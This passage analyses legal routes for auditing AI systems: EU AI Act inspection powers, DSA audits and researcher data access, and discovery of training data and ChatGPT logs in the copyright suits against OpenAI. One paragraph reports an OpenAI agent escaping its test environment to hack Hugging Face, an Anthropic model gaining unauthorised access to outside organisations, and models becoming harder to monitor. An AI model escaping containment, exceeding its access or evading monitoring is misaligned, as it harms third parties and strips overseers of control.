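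The AI Act gives additional powers to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale obey the law. These powers mainly concern high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring. Suppose an authority suspects that a recruitment program ranks older applicants too low. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, the provider must give the authority full access to the program's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority needs them. This access can be remote.

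The authority can read the source code only if it gives reasons and needs the code to judge whether the program meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks possible with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Article 74 does not mention model weights, so a provider could dispute whether weights count as source code. Article 21 also lets authorities request the logs that a high-risk system records automatically, if the provider controls them.

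The training data might show that the developer had included few older people, but not whom employers went on to hire. The authority would have to ask the employers for that information. It may be able to do so because Article 74 extends its general powers over product suppliers to organisations that use AI systems. Obermeyer and colleagues used later outcomes of this kind to find the fault in the health algorithm.

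Authorities cannot yet do much of this. The 2026 Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as Cuatrecasas reports, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, an authority has no high-risk requirements to check a system against, so it has no grounds to demand source code under Article 74. Many member states were also slow to set up their authorities. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

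### Evaluations of general-purpose models

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, with powers that have applied since 2 August 2026. It can first request documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If these are insufficient to judge whether a provider complies, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

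The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what access the Commission can request when it evaluates an AI model. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and for permission to inspect and change the model's state while using it. It can ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. These powers go well beyond the black-box access most external evaluators of leading models have had.

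The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Evaluators working on a developer's terms often lack this protection for their test questions.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions training data or interaction logs. The Commission would probably have to request them under Article 91, as information necessary to assess compliance. It could therefore learn from an evaluation that a model can give dangerous advice, but it would need to make a separate request to find out how often the model has done so.

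When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with other providers, over at least the previous 12 months. This guards against evaluators who hope for more work from the company they are examining. It may also count against some of the most experienced evaluators, who learned to test advanced models under agreements with developers. Providers can object that an expert is not independent or qualified, but the Commission decides whether to accept the objection.

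A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they secure their models, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of them had not published the training data summary that the AI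 Act requires.

In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The incidents led to further questions, and both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

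Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers had planned trials in mind, and an accidental escape is not much like a planned trial. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to demand records of what a model did before release, which is when developers first see many dangerous abilities.

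In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission does not appear to have used its power to evaluate a model by early December. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls informal talks with providers its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy organisations and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell urge the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A company's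 written answers are better evidence than its publicity because it can be fined for misleading answers, but they contain only what the company has found and chosen to record.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited until September for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which selected partners had received three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Article 92 gives its powers to the Commission, not ENISA, so the agency probably needed Anthropic's agreement.

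| Power | Who can use it | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR orders and audits | National data protection authorities | Use of personal data, including for training | In force |
| AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Documents and information about general-purpose models | In force since 2 August; first used on 24 August |
| AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission and its appointed experts | General-purpose models, including weights and source code | In force since 2 August; no known use |
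| AI Act, Article 74 | National market surveillance authorities | Documentation, data sets and source code of high-risk systems | High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly outside audit of very large platforms and search engines, which are those the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audit firm checks whether the company has met its DSA duties, including assessing and reducing the risks its service creates. The audit covers AI that is part of the service, such as a system that recommends videos or a chatbot built into a social network. The AI Act does not require a yearly outside audit of general-purpose models.

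The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. It cannot refuse by citing trade secrecy, because the auditors have to keep what they learn confidential. The auditors are therefore entitled to more access than almost any academic gets.

However, the company chooses and pays the audit firm. Article 37 includes rules meant to protect the firm's independence. The firm cannot sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or charge a fee that depends on the result. But the firm still has a commercial reason not to upset a client that can hire another firm next year. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission appoints the experts who evaluate models.

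The audits published in late 2026 include at least one clearly unfavourable verdict. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The case shows that a paid auditor can criticise its client, but the first bad rating did not persuade Pornhub to introduce the checks, and an auditor cannot force it to.

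Platforms also publish their own risk assessments, which cover generative AI much more this year. TikTok reports labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. Without an estimate of how many TikTok missed, readers can learn little from the figure about how well its labelling works. An audit firm could ask for the data needed for that estimate, but a reader of the report cannot. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the reports measure companies against the risks named in the DSA and do not establish whether users are safe.

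Before publishing an audit report, the company may remove confidential information and anything that could weaken its security, endanger public security or harm users. It must send the full report to the Commission and to its national regulator, with reasons for each removal. The regulators can therefore challenge excessive removals, but other readers have to judge the auditor's conclusion without seeing what was removed.

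### The copyright suits against OpenAI

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Discovery has given OpenAI's opponents access to training data and chat logs that no academic has been able to demand. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other newspapers and authors have brought similar cases.

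**Inspecting the training data.** In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company on how they would examine its training data. Their representatives would work at OpenAI's office in San Francisco on a secured computer with no internet connection. The representatives had to sign confidentiality agreements and leave their own computers and recording devices outside. They could take notes but not copy the data.

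In the New York case, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers and experts two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) to search for the papers' articles. In November 2024, the newspapers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to show where their articles had been used. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change in settings that they had requested.

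Inspectors can establish that an article is in the training data and count the copies, which black-box testing can't do reliably. But the inspected company ran the machines, and its staff destroyed the inspectors' work by mistake. An auditor in the same position would want to keep their own copies of search results, even if the training data could not leave the building.

OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. The newspapers suing OpenAI feared that people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles were especially likely to delete their chats, which would destroy evidence of copying. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it.

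OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users and that the newspapers were only guessing about who deleted chats. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld the order in June. Business customers were exempt if they used ChatGPT Enterprise or had contracts that provided for no storage, but most ordinary users were not. The court also refused to let individual users join the case to oppose the order. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

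For users in the EU, the order was in tension with the GDPR's right to erasure. The GDPR lets a controller keep data that are necessary for legal claims, but it is doubtful whether that justifies keeping the deleted chats of millions of people with no connection to the case. The order shows that a court can preserve evidence that would otherwise be routinely deleted, a power that auditors investigating past harm don't have.

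**Handing over 20 million logs.** OpenAI had tens of billions of chat logs, and the newspapers suing it initially asked for 120 million. They accepted OpenAI's proposal of a 20 million log sample with identifying details removed. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

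OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, and that handing them over would expose the private conversations of uninvolved people. Removing names does not fully protect these people, because the text itself can still identify them.

The judges rejected the objection for two main reasons. First, chats that do not reproduce the plaintiffs' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. For example, they might show whether ChatGPT replaces newspapers or serves other purposes. Second, Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang found users sufficiently protected by the reduction to 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. In her view, OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk given the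 protective order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

OpenAI also argued that the court should have chosen the company's less intrusive search. Stein replied that no case law required a judge to order the least burdensome form of discovery. He also distinguished chats from secretly recorded phone calls because users had sent their words to OpenAI voluntarily. This argument is weaker than the one based on safeguards, because people who confide in a chatbot know that the company receives their words, but few expect a newspaper's lawyers to read them.

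The GDPR would have favored the opposite decision. Under its legitimate interest test, the search that Stein was free to disregard would have been central to the argument, but only if it was as effective as handing over the whole sample.

Whether a search would have been equally effective depends on what the plaintiffs want to know. If *p* is the share of relevant chats and *n* the size of a random sample, the expected number of relevant chats is *np*, and the typical relative error in estimating a small share is about

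1/√(*np*).

By OpenAI's own figure, *p*, the share of relevant chats, could be at most 0.0001. At that value, 20 million logs would contain about 2,000 relevant chats, and the error would be roughly 2%. A search of those logs would find at most the same 2,000, and in practice it would miss chats in which the model paraphrased an article or the user never named the newspaper. The plaintiffs could not measure how many it had missed without seeing the rest of the logs.

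Auditors could use the sample to estimate, for example, how often ChatGPT gave medical advice, and to read what it said. The sample would be less useful for finding very rare harms, because a harm that occurs once in ten million chats would appear only about twice. The logs also run only from December 2022 to November 2024, so they cannot show how people use current models. Because OpenAI sampled conversations rather than users, auditors could rarely follow one person over several weeks.

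The suits were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports authors who want their work widely read. The court has not yet decided whether training on the articles was fair use.

### What those with access may tell others

A protective order usually lets only outside lawyers and approved experts see the most sensitive material, and only for the purposes of the lawsuit. Reporters at The New York Times cannot read the chats for an article on how people use ChatGPT, even though the newspaper won access to them. An expert who found a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm could not publish it without the court's permission.

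Findings from the logs could still become public if a party cites them in a motion or at trial, because US courts presume that the public may see documents on which a judge relies. The judge can keep parts secret, however, and material that neither side files normally stays confidential. Protective orders commonly require the parties to return or destroy that material when the case ends. If OpenAI and the newspapers settled, the public might never learn what was in the logs.

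European regulators have a similar duty of secrecy. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). An exception covers disclosures that EU trade secrets law protects, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Independent experts who evaluate models must also commit to confidentiality.

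A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because authorities must meet an undefined "strictly necessary" test while companies can just assert that something is secret. The objection to the test seems overstated, since the test limits how much data authorities may request, which is a normal restriction on a regulator. Unsupported claims of secrecy are a real danger, but the Commission's July regulation reduces it. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify its claim of secrecy for each document and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a chance to object.

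These rules govern the Commission's proceedings, not those of national authorities, and mainly protect the accused company's right to see the evidence against it. They do not require the Commission to publish a full evaluation. If the Commission concluded that a model was safe, outsiders might learn the conclusion without seeing the tests behind it. The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to the same access to check that conclusion.

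## Researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives independent researchers a right to obtain data from the services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Act has no such right. Most of the designated services are social networks, shops and other websites, but they use AI to recommend posts, remove content and answer searches. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list.

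The research must help people understand a "systemic risk" in the EU or judge what the company is doing about it. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors or users' mental wellbeing. A study of whether a video app recommends self-harm content to teenagers would qualify.

### Public and non-public data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that is already public on the service, such as posts and comments. Researchers need this right because they can't collect millions of posts by hand, and companies often forbid automated collection. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must respond without undue delay and provide the data in real time if technically possible, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

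Paragraph 4 covers data that is not public. A Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the DSA, decides whether the researcher may have this data.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the request | The company | The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Researchers who also belong to a research organisation |
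| Examples | Posts, comments, public view counts | Records of what each user saw, results of product tests, moderation records |
| Duty to publish | None | Results must be free to read |
| Available since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

The definition of a research organisation comes from EU copyright law. It covers universities and other bodies whose main goal is research and that either are non-profit or have a recognised public interest mission. The DSA's preamble adds civil society organisations that do scientific research to support such a mission. Most journalists and commercial audit firms therefore cannot use paragraph 4, even for a project that meets the EDPB's six factors for scientific research.

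### How to apply for non-public data

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* sets out the procedure for researcher access. A university team might, for example, want to know whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, stop people from visiting news sites.

The team can start with Google's data catalogue. Every designated company must publish a description of the data researchers can request and suggest how to access it. The catalogue need not be complete, and the team can ask for data it leaves out.

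The regulation's preamble gives examples of data researchers can request, including individual users' histories of what they saw and did, data used to personalise recommendations, records of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. If Google had shown AI Overviews to a random half of users, the difference in visits to news sites between the two halves would measure the effect of the summaries. Without such a test, the team would have to compare searches that differ in other ways, since Google may show summaries mainly for questions people can answer without opening a website.

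The team applies through the Commission's online portal. The team must describe the data, explain why the research needs them and for how long, set out how it will protect them, and disclose its funding. Each member must prove affiliation with a research organisation, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. If some of the data are available elsewhere, the team must justify asking for them, for example by explaining that the public version is unreliable.

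An applicant can send the application to the coordinator in its own country or to the one where the company is based. The first gives only an initial assessment, and the second decides. For Google, the deciding coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Of the 25 services designated at the time, 15 were its responsibility, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). The regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, and expects applicants to check first whether public data would be enough.

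If the coordinator approves the team, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which requires it to provide the data by a set date. The coordinator also publishes a summary of the request on the portal, so other researchers can see what data the company holds.

The coordinator decides how the team will access the data, taking into account users' privacy and the company's trade secrets. It may let the team download the data or require the researchers to work in a secure research environment run by the company or someone else. The company must supply the documentation needed to understand the data. It cannot add its own conditions on how the team handles personal data, or restrict standard analysis software, unless the reasoned request provides for this.

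Under Article 40(5), the company can ask the coordinator to change the request on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose either another way to provide the data or different data that would be sufficient for the research. According to the preamble to the Commission's regulation, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal. The company therefore has to justify its secrecy claim to the coordinator, which can reject it.

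A company that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part and may invite the researchers to join. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| The company asks for changes | 15 days |
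| The coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| The company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| The mediation ends | 40 working days |

If every stage takes the full time allowed, the process lasts 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. That excludes public holidays, any extension, and the time the company has to deliver the data. The company can also go to court at any point. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's note for companies, explains that a company in Ireland that thinks a researcher should get no data may need to challenge the reasoned request quickly under Irish broadcasting law. By then, Google might have replaced the model that wrote the summaries, though its records could still show what the earlier model did.

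### How a reasoned request changes the GDPR analysis

The developer's freedom to refuse and the lack of an exception for health data are the main obstacles to the self-harm study, and a reasoned request could remove both. According to the preamble to the European Commission's regulation, Article 40(4) legally obliges the developer to provide the data, which gives it a legal basis under the GDPR for doing so. The preamble also states that the regulation meets the requirements of Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, the exception for substantial public interest. The developer would not need users' consent or have to weigh the researchers' interest against its users' rights.

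The researchers must still name their own legal basis for processing the data in the application and, for sensitive data, the exception that allows them to process it. The coordinator can consult a data protection authority about this, and that authority can still investigate the researchers later.

A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create rules by itself, so a court could still decide that the exception for sensitive data needs a firmer basis. The data protection authorities' main guidance on the two laws does not address this question. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September, cover the risk assessments that platforms must carry out and the codes of conduct they can sign, but have no section on researcher access under Article 40. University lawyers therefore have to combine the Commission's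 preamble with the EDPB's draft guidelines on scientific research, and a cautious lawyer may advise against applying for access.

### What has happened to the applications

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is a first-hand account of what went wrong when one of the first teams to apply sought data from TikTok. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that TikTok's own research tool did not supply reliably, as well as non-public data on reported content, sharing outside the app and how TikTok enforces its rules.

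A research team applied for data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, through the Dutch coordinator. On 19 February 2026 the Irish coordinator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. The team had not proved its status as researchers, because its documents were not in a language the Irish coordinator accepts. It had also said too little about its independence from commercial interests, its security measures, why it needed the data for the period requested, and how it would publish results without exposing users.

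Some of these faults were formalities, and the team had little guidance to follow. MLex reported the Irish coordinator's guidance for applicants the day after the rejection, in *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026). But Goanta and Iamnitchi do not mainly blame the regulator. They had prepared the application as they would a grant proposal, and concluded that applying is a legal procedure and that a university should prepare the application with its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer.

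Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and AI features were among the main subjects. On 20 May, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access but national regulators were getting closer to granting it.

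Two sources from September disagree about whether this had changed. On 4 September, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, was already using its vetted-researcher access to study Google's AI Overviews. On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave a conference talk on Article 40. Notes on the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) record that coordinators had not approved any application for non-public data.

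Weller's account is almost certainly right. Vermeulen and Lemoine link to a press release from the day the new rules took effect in October 2025, in which AlgorithmWatch announced that it was requesting the data but did not claim to have received any. AlgorithmWatch wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. An application is easy to mistake for access because the law calls the procedure "data access".

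No approval seems to have been reported by early December 2026, so the procedure has apparently not given any researcher non-public data in the more than 13 months since it opened. Thirteen months is much longer than the 80 working days coordinators normally have to decide, although some of the 49 applications arrived later and coordinators can extend the deadline. According to Bruns's notes, coordinators question applicants in several rounds before they consider approval.

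It is too early to conclude that the procedure cannot work. The first applicants had to work out what the coordinators wanted, whereas later applicants can use the published guidance. But no coordinator has sent a reasoned request yet, so nobody knows how companies will respond to one.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

Researchers who cannot get public data can complain to the Commission or a coordinator. The Commission does not rule on individual refusals, but it can investigate a company that seems to be obstructing researchers generally, and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It is not yet clear whether researchers can sue the company themselves, because the case law has not settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA against the largest platforms (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

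In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for obstructing researchers, using misleading "verified" badges and keeping an inadequate archive of adverts. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes the reasoning, which became widely available after a US House committee released the decision to support its argument that EU law censors speech. The Commission found that X had set restrictive conditions on who could apply for access, delayed its reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting public data themselves.

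The Commission's interpretation of paragraph 12 in the decision would also help auditors of other services. Under this interpretation, platforms may not set prices that restrict research, turn researchers away because of their affiliation or location, or use their terms of service to ban scraping of public data. The Commission also rejected X's narrow view of what counts as research on systemic risks.

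X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan to correct the violations, and the Commission approved a plan in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Commission had issued its preliminary findings against X two years earlier, in July 2024. During those two years, a researcher studying an election would have had to use whatever data X chose to provide.

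In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. AliExpress had avoided such a finding by making binding commitments in June 2025 that included giving researchers access to its public data.

Meta has since settled other parts of its case. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*). Meta has four months to carry them out (The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026)). On 3 December the Commission issued further preliminary findings against the company, this time about scam adverts (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The findings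 about researchers therefore seem unresolved for both Meta and TikTok.

All these cases concern public data. They show that the Commission will fine a company for obstructing researchers, but not whether it would enforce a request for non-public data, where companies have more to lose and can make stronger claims about privacy and secrecy.

### Whether ChatGPT's designation covers ordinary chats

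On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It also designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms, which brought the total to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. OpenAI's new duties, which include giving researchers access to data, start in January 2027.

The DSA has no category for chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT now does this. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the 45 million needed for designation. But ChatGPT also answers many questions using only what the model learned in training, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Auditors need to know whether they can request data about those answers too.

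On a narrow reading, the designation covers only ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI became subject to these duties because of that function, and the 159.1 million users are people who used it. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention Snapchat as a precedent, because the Commission designated it for its social network and not for its messaging service. The designation would then not cover a conversation in which someone tells ChatGPT about an eating disorder and gets an answer without a web search.

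Those who favour a broader reading can point to Article 34, which requires a designated company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. They add that the designation does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. Article 40 refers to the risks described in Article 34, so researchers should be able to request data about chats if chats are a source of those risks.

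The broader reading seems persuasive for the model but weaker for the chats. The model that writes ordinary answers also summarises web pages for people who search, so its training, filters and choice of sources affect the search service even on the narrow reading, as Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue. A private conversation that never involved a search is further from the DSA's definition of a search engine, and OpenAI can cite its users' privacy as well as the limits of the designation.

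Many conversations will not fit neatly into either category, because ChatGPT may search the web for one answer and not for the next. Users may not notice the difference. A researcher could ask for conversations that included at least one search. OpenAI might agree to provide only the answers that drew on a search, but the researcher could reply that an answer's effect depends on what the user said before it. A sample of conversations with at least one search would still leave out people who never triggered one, and they may include many who use ChatGPT for company or emotional support.

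Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, would probably decide this question first, because OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland. Courts might rule on it later. If a team applied in early January 2027, the coordinator's decision could take until late April even without an extension. OpenAI could also challenge the designation itself. Amazon and Zalando both lost such challenges in the EU's General Court and have appealed, according to Peers.

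### What researchers could ask OpenAI for

Requests about sources and links have the best chance of succeeding, because they concern search directly. The AI Overviews question also applies to ChatGPT. A team could ask which websites it retrieved, which it cited and how often users opened them. The DSA lists media pluralism among the rights that systemic risks can affect, so the purpose should not be hard to justify.

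| Research question | Data to request | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Does ChatGPT reduce visits to news sites? | Pages retrieved, cited and opened, by country and date | Trade secrecy about how it ranks sources |
| Does it mislead voters? | A sample of searches and answers about an EU election | Personal data in the prompts |
| Do new safeguards work? | Results of A/B tests, records of changes to filters | Security, if the details would help people evade the filters |
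| How does it answer users who mention self-harm? | Whole conversations, linked by a code for each user | Whether ordinary chats are covered; sensitive data |
| Did biased training text affect its answers? | Parts of the training data | Necessity, trade secrecy, the size of the data |

Many of these requests could be met with totals or coded records. The self-harm study needs the text itself, and a coordinator would probably require the team to read it in a secure environment.

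White-box access is less likely. None of the examples in the Commission's regulation mentions model weights, and OpenAI could argue that weights are not the kind of data the law was meant to cover. It could also argue that copying them outside the company would create the kind of vulnerability that Article 40(5) covers. A researcher who wanted to test the model's internals would have a better chance of getting the results of specific tests that OpenAI had already run.

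Access to public data will probably yield little from ChatGPT, because most answers are visible only to the user who asked. It might cover conversations that users have shared through public links. OpenAI is also introducing adverts in ChatGPT across Europe and will have to publish an archive of them, which researchers will be able to study without applying for access.

### Which AI systems and risks fall outside

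Article 40 does not cover most of the systems that auditors worry about. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied and the Epic sepsis model are sold to hospitals and have no public users to count towards the threshold of 45 million. The same is true of most software for recruitment or credit scoring. A chatbot below the threshold is also excluded, even if it harms its users. So is a model that businesses build into their own products, unless one of those products is itself a designated service.

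The risk must also arise in the EU. Researchers do not have to be based there, according to Bruns's notes, so a university in Brazil could apply, but it could not use Article 40 to study how ChatGPT affected a Brazilian election. Teams must also apply separately for each platform, according to the notes. A team studying whether ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews sends more readers to newspapers would need two approvals, possibly with different conditions and granted months apart.

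### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the Commission's regulation defines "data", apart from referring to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to their advantage. She examined the catalogues that companies have published since November 2025 and ten company submissions to the consultation on the draft regulation. The submissions covered 15 of the 25 services then designated.

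Booking.com and Amazon argued that data should mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta did not want to be required to create new data. Annabell argues that companies generally favour ready-made quantitative datasets with all personal data removed. Such datasets suit quantitative researchers better than those who need to read documents or conversations.

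The catalogues reflect the same preferences, with some exceptions. Meta and Google mostly link to datasets and tools they already offered. TikTok, Amazon and Temu list mainly numerical measures. Zalando, a German fashion shop, offers the widest range, including A/B tests and documents about moderation.

The narrow definition is hard to reconcile with the regulation's preamble, which mentions comments, archives of moderated content and records of changes to systems. The catalogues do not bind researchers either. Meta's objection is more serious, because a company can ask for changes to a request by saying that it does not have the data. If OpenAI had never labelled which chats mention self-harm, it could say that it has no dataset of them. The researchers would then have to request a broader set of chats and label them themselves, and the broader request would be harder to justify as necessary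 and proportionate.

Researchers also have to describe the data they request precisely without knowing what the company stores. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society, identified this problem from pilot studies. The companies' data catalogues were supposed to solve it, but Weller called them underdeveloped and superficial. GESIS planned to launch a public monitor of the catalogues, which would make it easier to see which companies disclose least.

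### The burden on small teams

Applicants have to show that they can protect the data they receive. Bruns's notes mention data management plans, data protection impact assessments and compliance with ISO 27001 and 27002, international standards for information security. A large university may have staff who can document all this, but a non-profit with three researchers probably does not, and may have to pay for outside help before it knows whether it will get any data. If two institutions work together, they also need to agree on common security rules and on who is liable for a leak.

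Strict checks are reasonable when a team wants to read strangers' conversations or learn how a company detects abuse. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept them even though their own application failed. But the regulation lets coordinators adjust the conditions to the sensitivity of the data, and a request for weekly click totals should not need the same safeguards as a request for chats. Shared facilities that already meet the standards could also reduce the burden, because teams would not have to build their own. GESIS has begun to advise applicants.

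The coordinator can end access after approval if the researchers no longer meet the conditions. The researchers may also be unable to show the data to anyone outside the approved team, and Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that this makes peer review difficult. The results will be free for the public to read, but another group that doubts them may have to apply for access itself to check them.

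## Sharing data with identities removed

A developer that removes people's identities from its records may be able to share the records without a court order or a regulator's approval. If the result is legally anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies. The usual methods are to delete identifiers, suppress rare records, add random noise or replace the real records with artificial ones. All of these methods remove information that an auditor might need.

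### Deleting names and numbers

The simplest way to remove identities is to delete names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, as HIPAA's safe harbor requires. Software can find phone numbers by their pattern and can learn to recognise most names.

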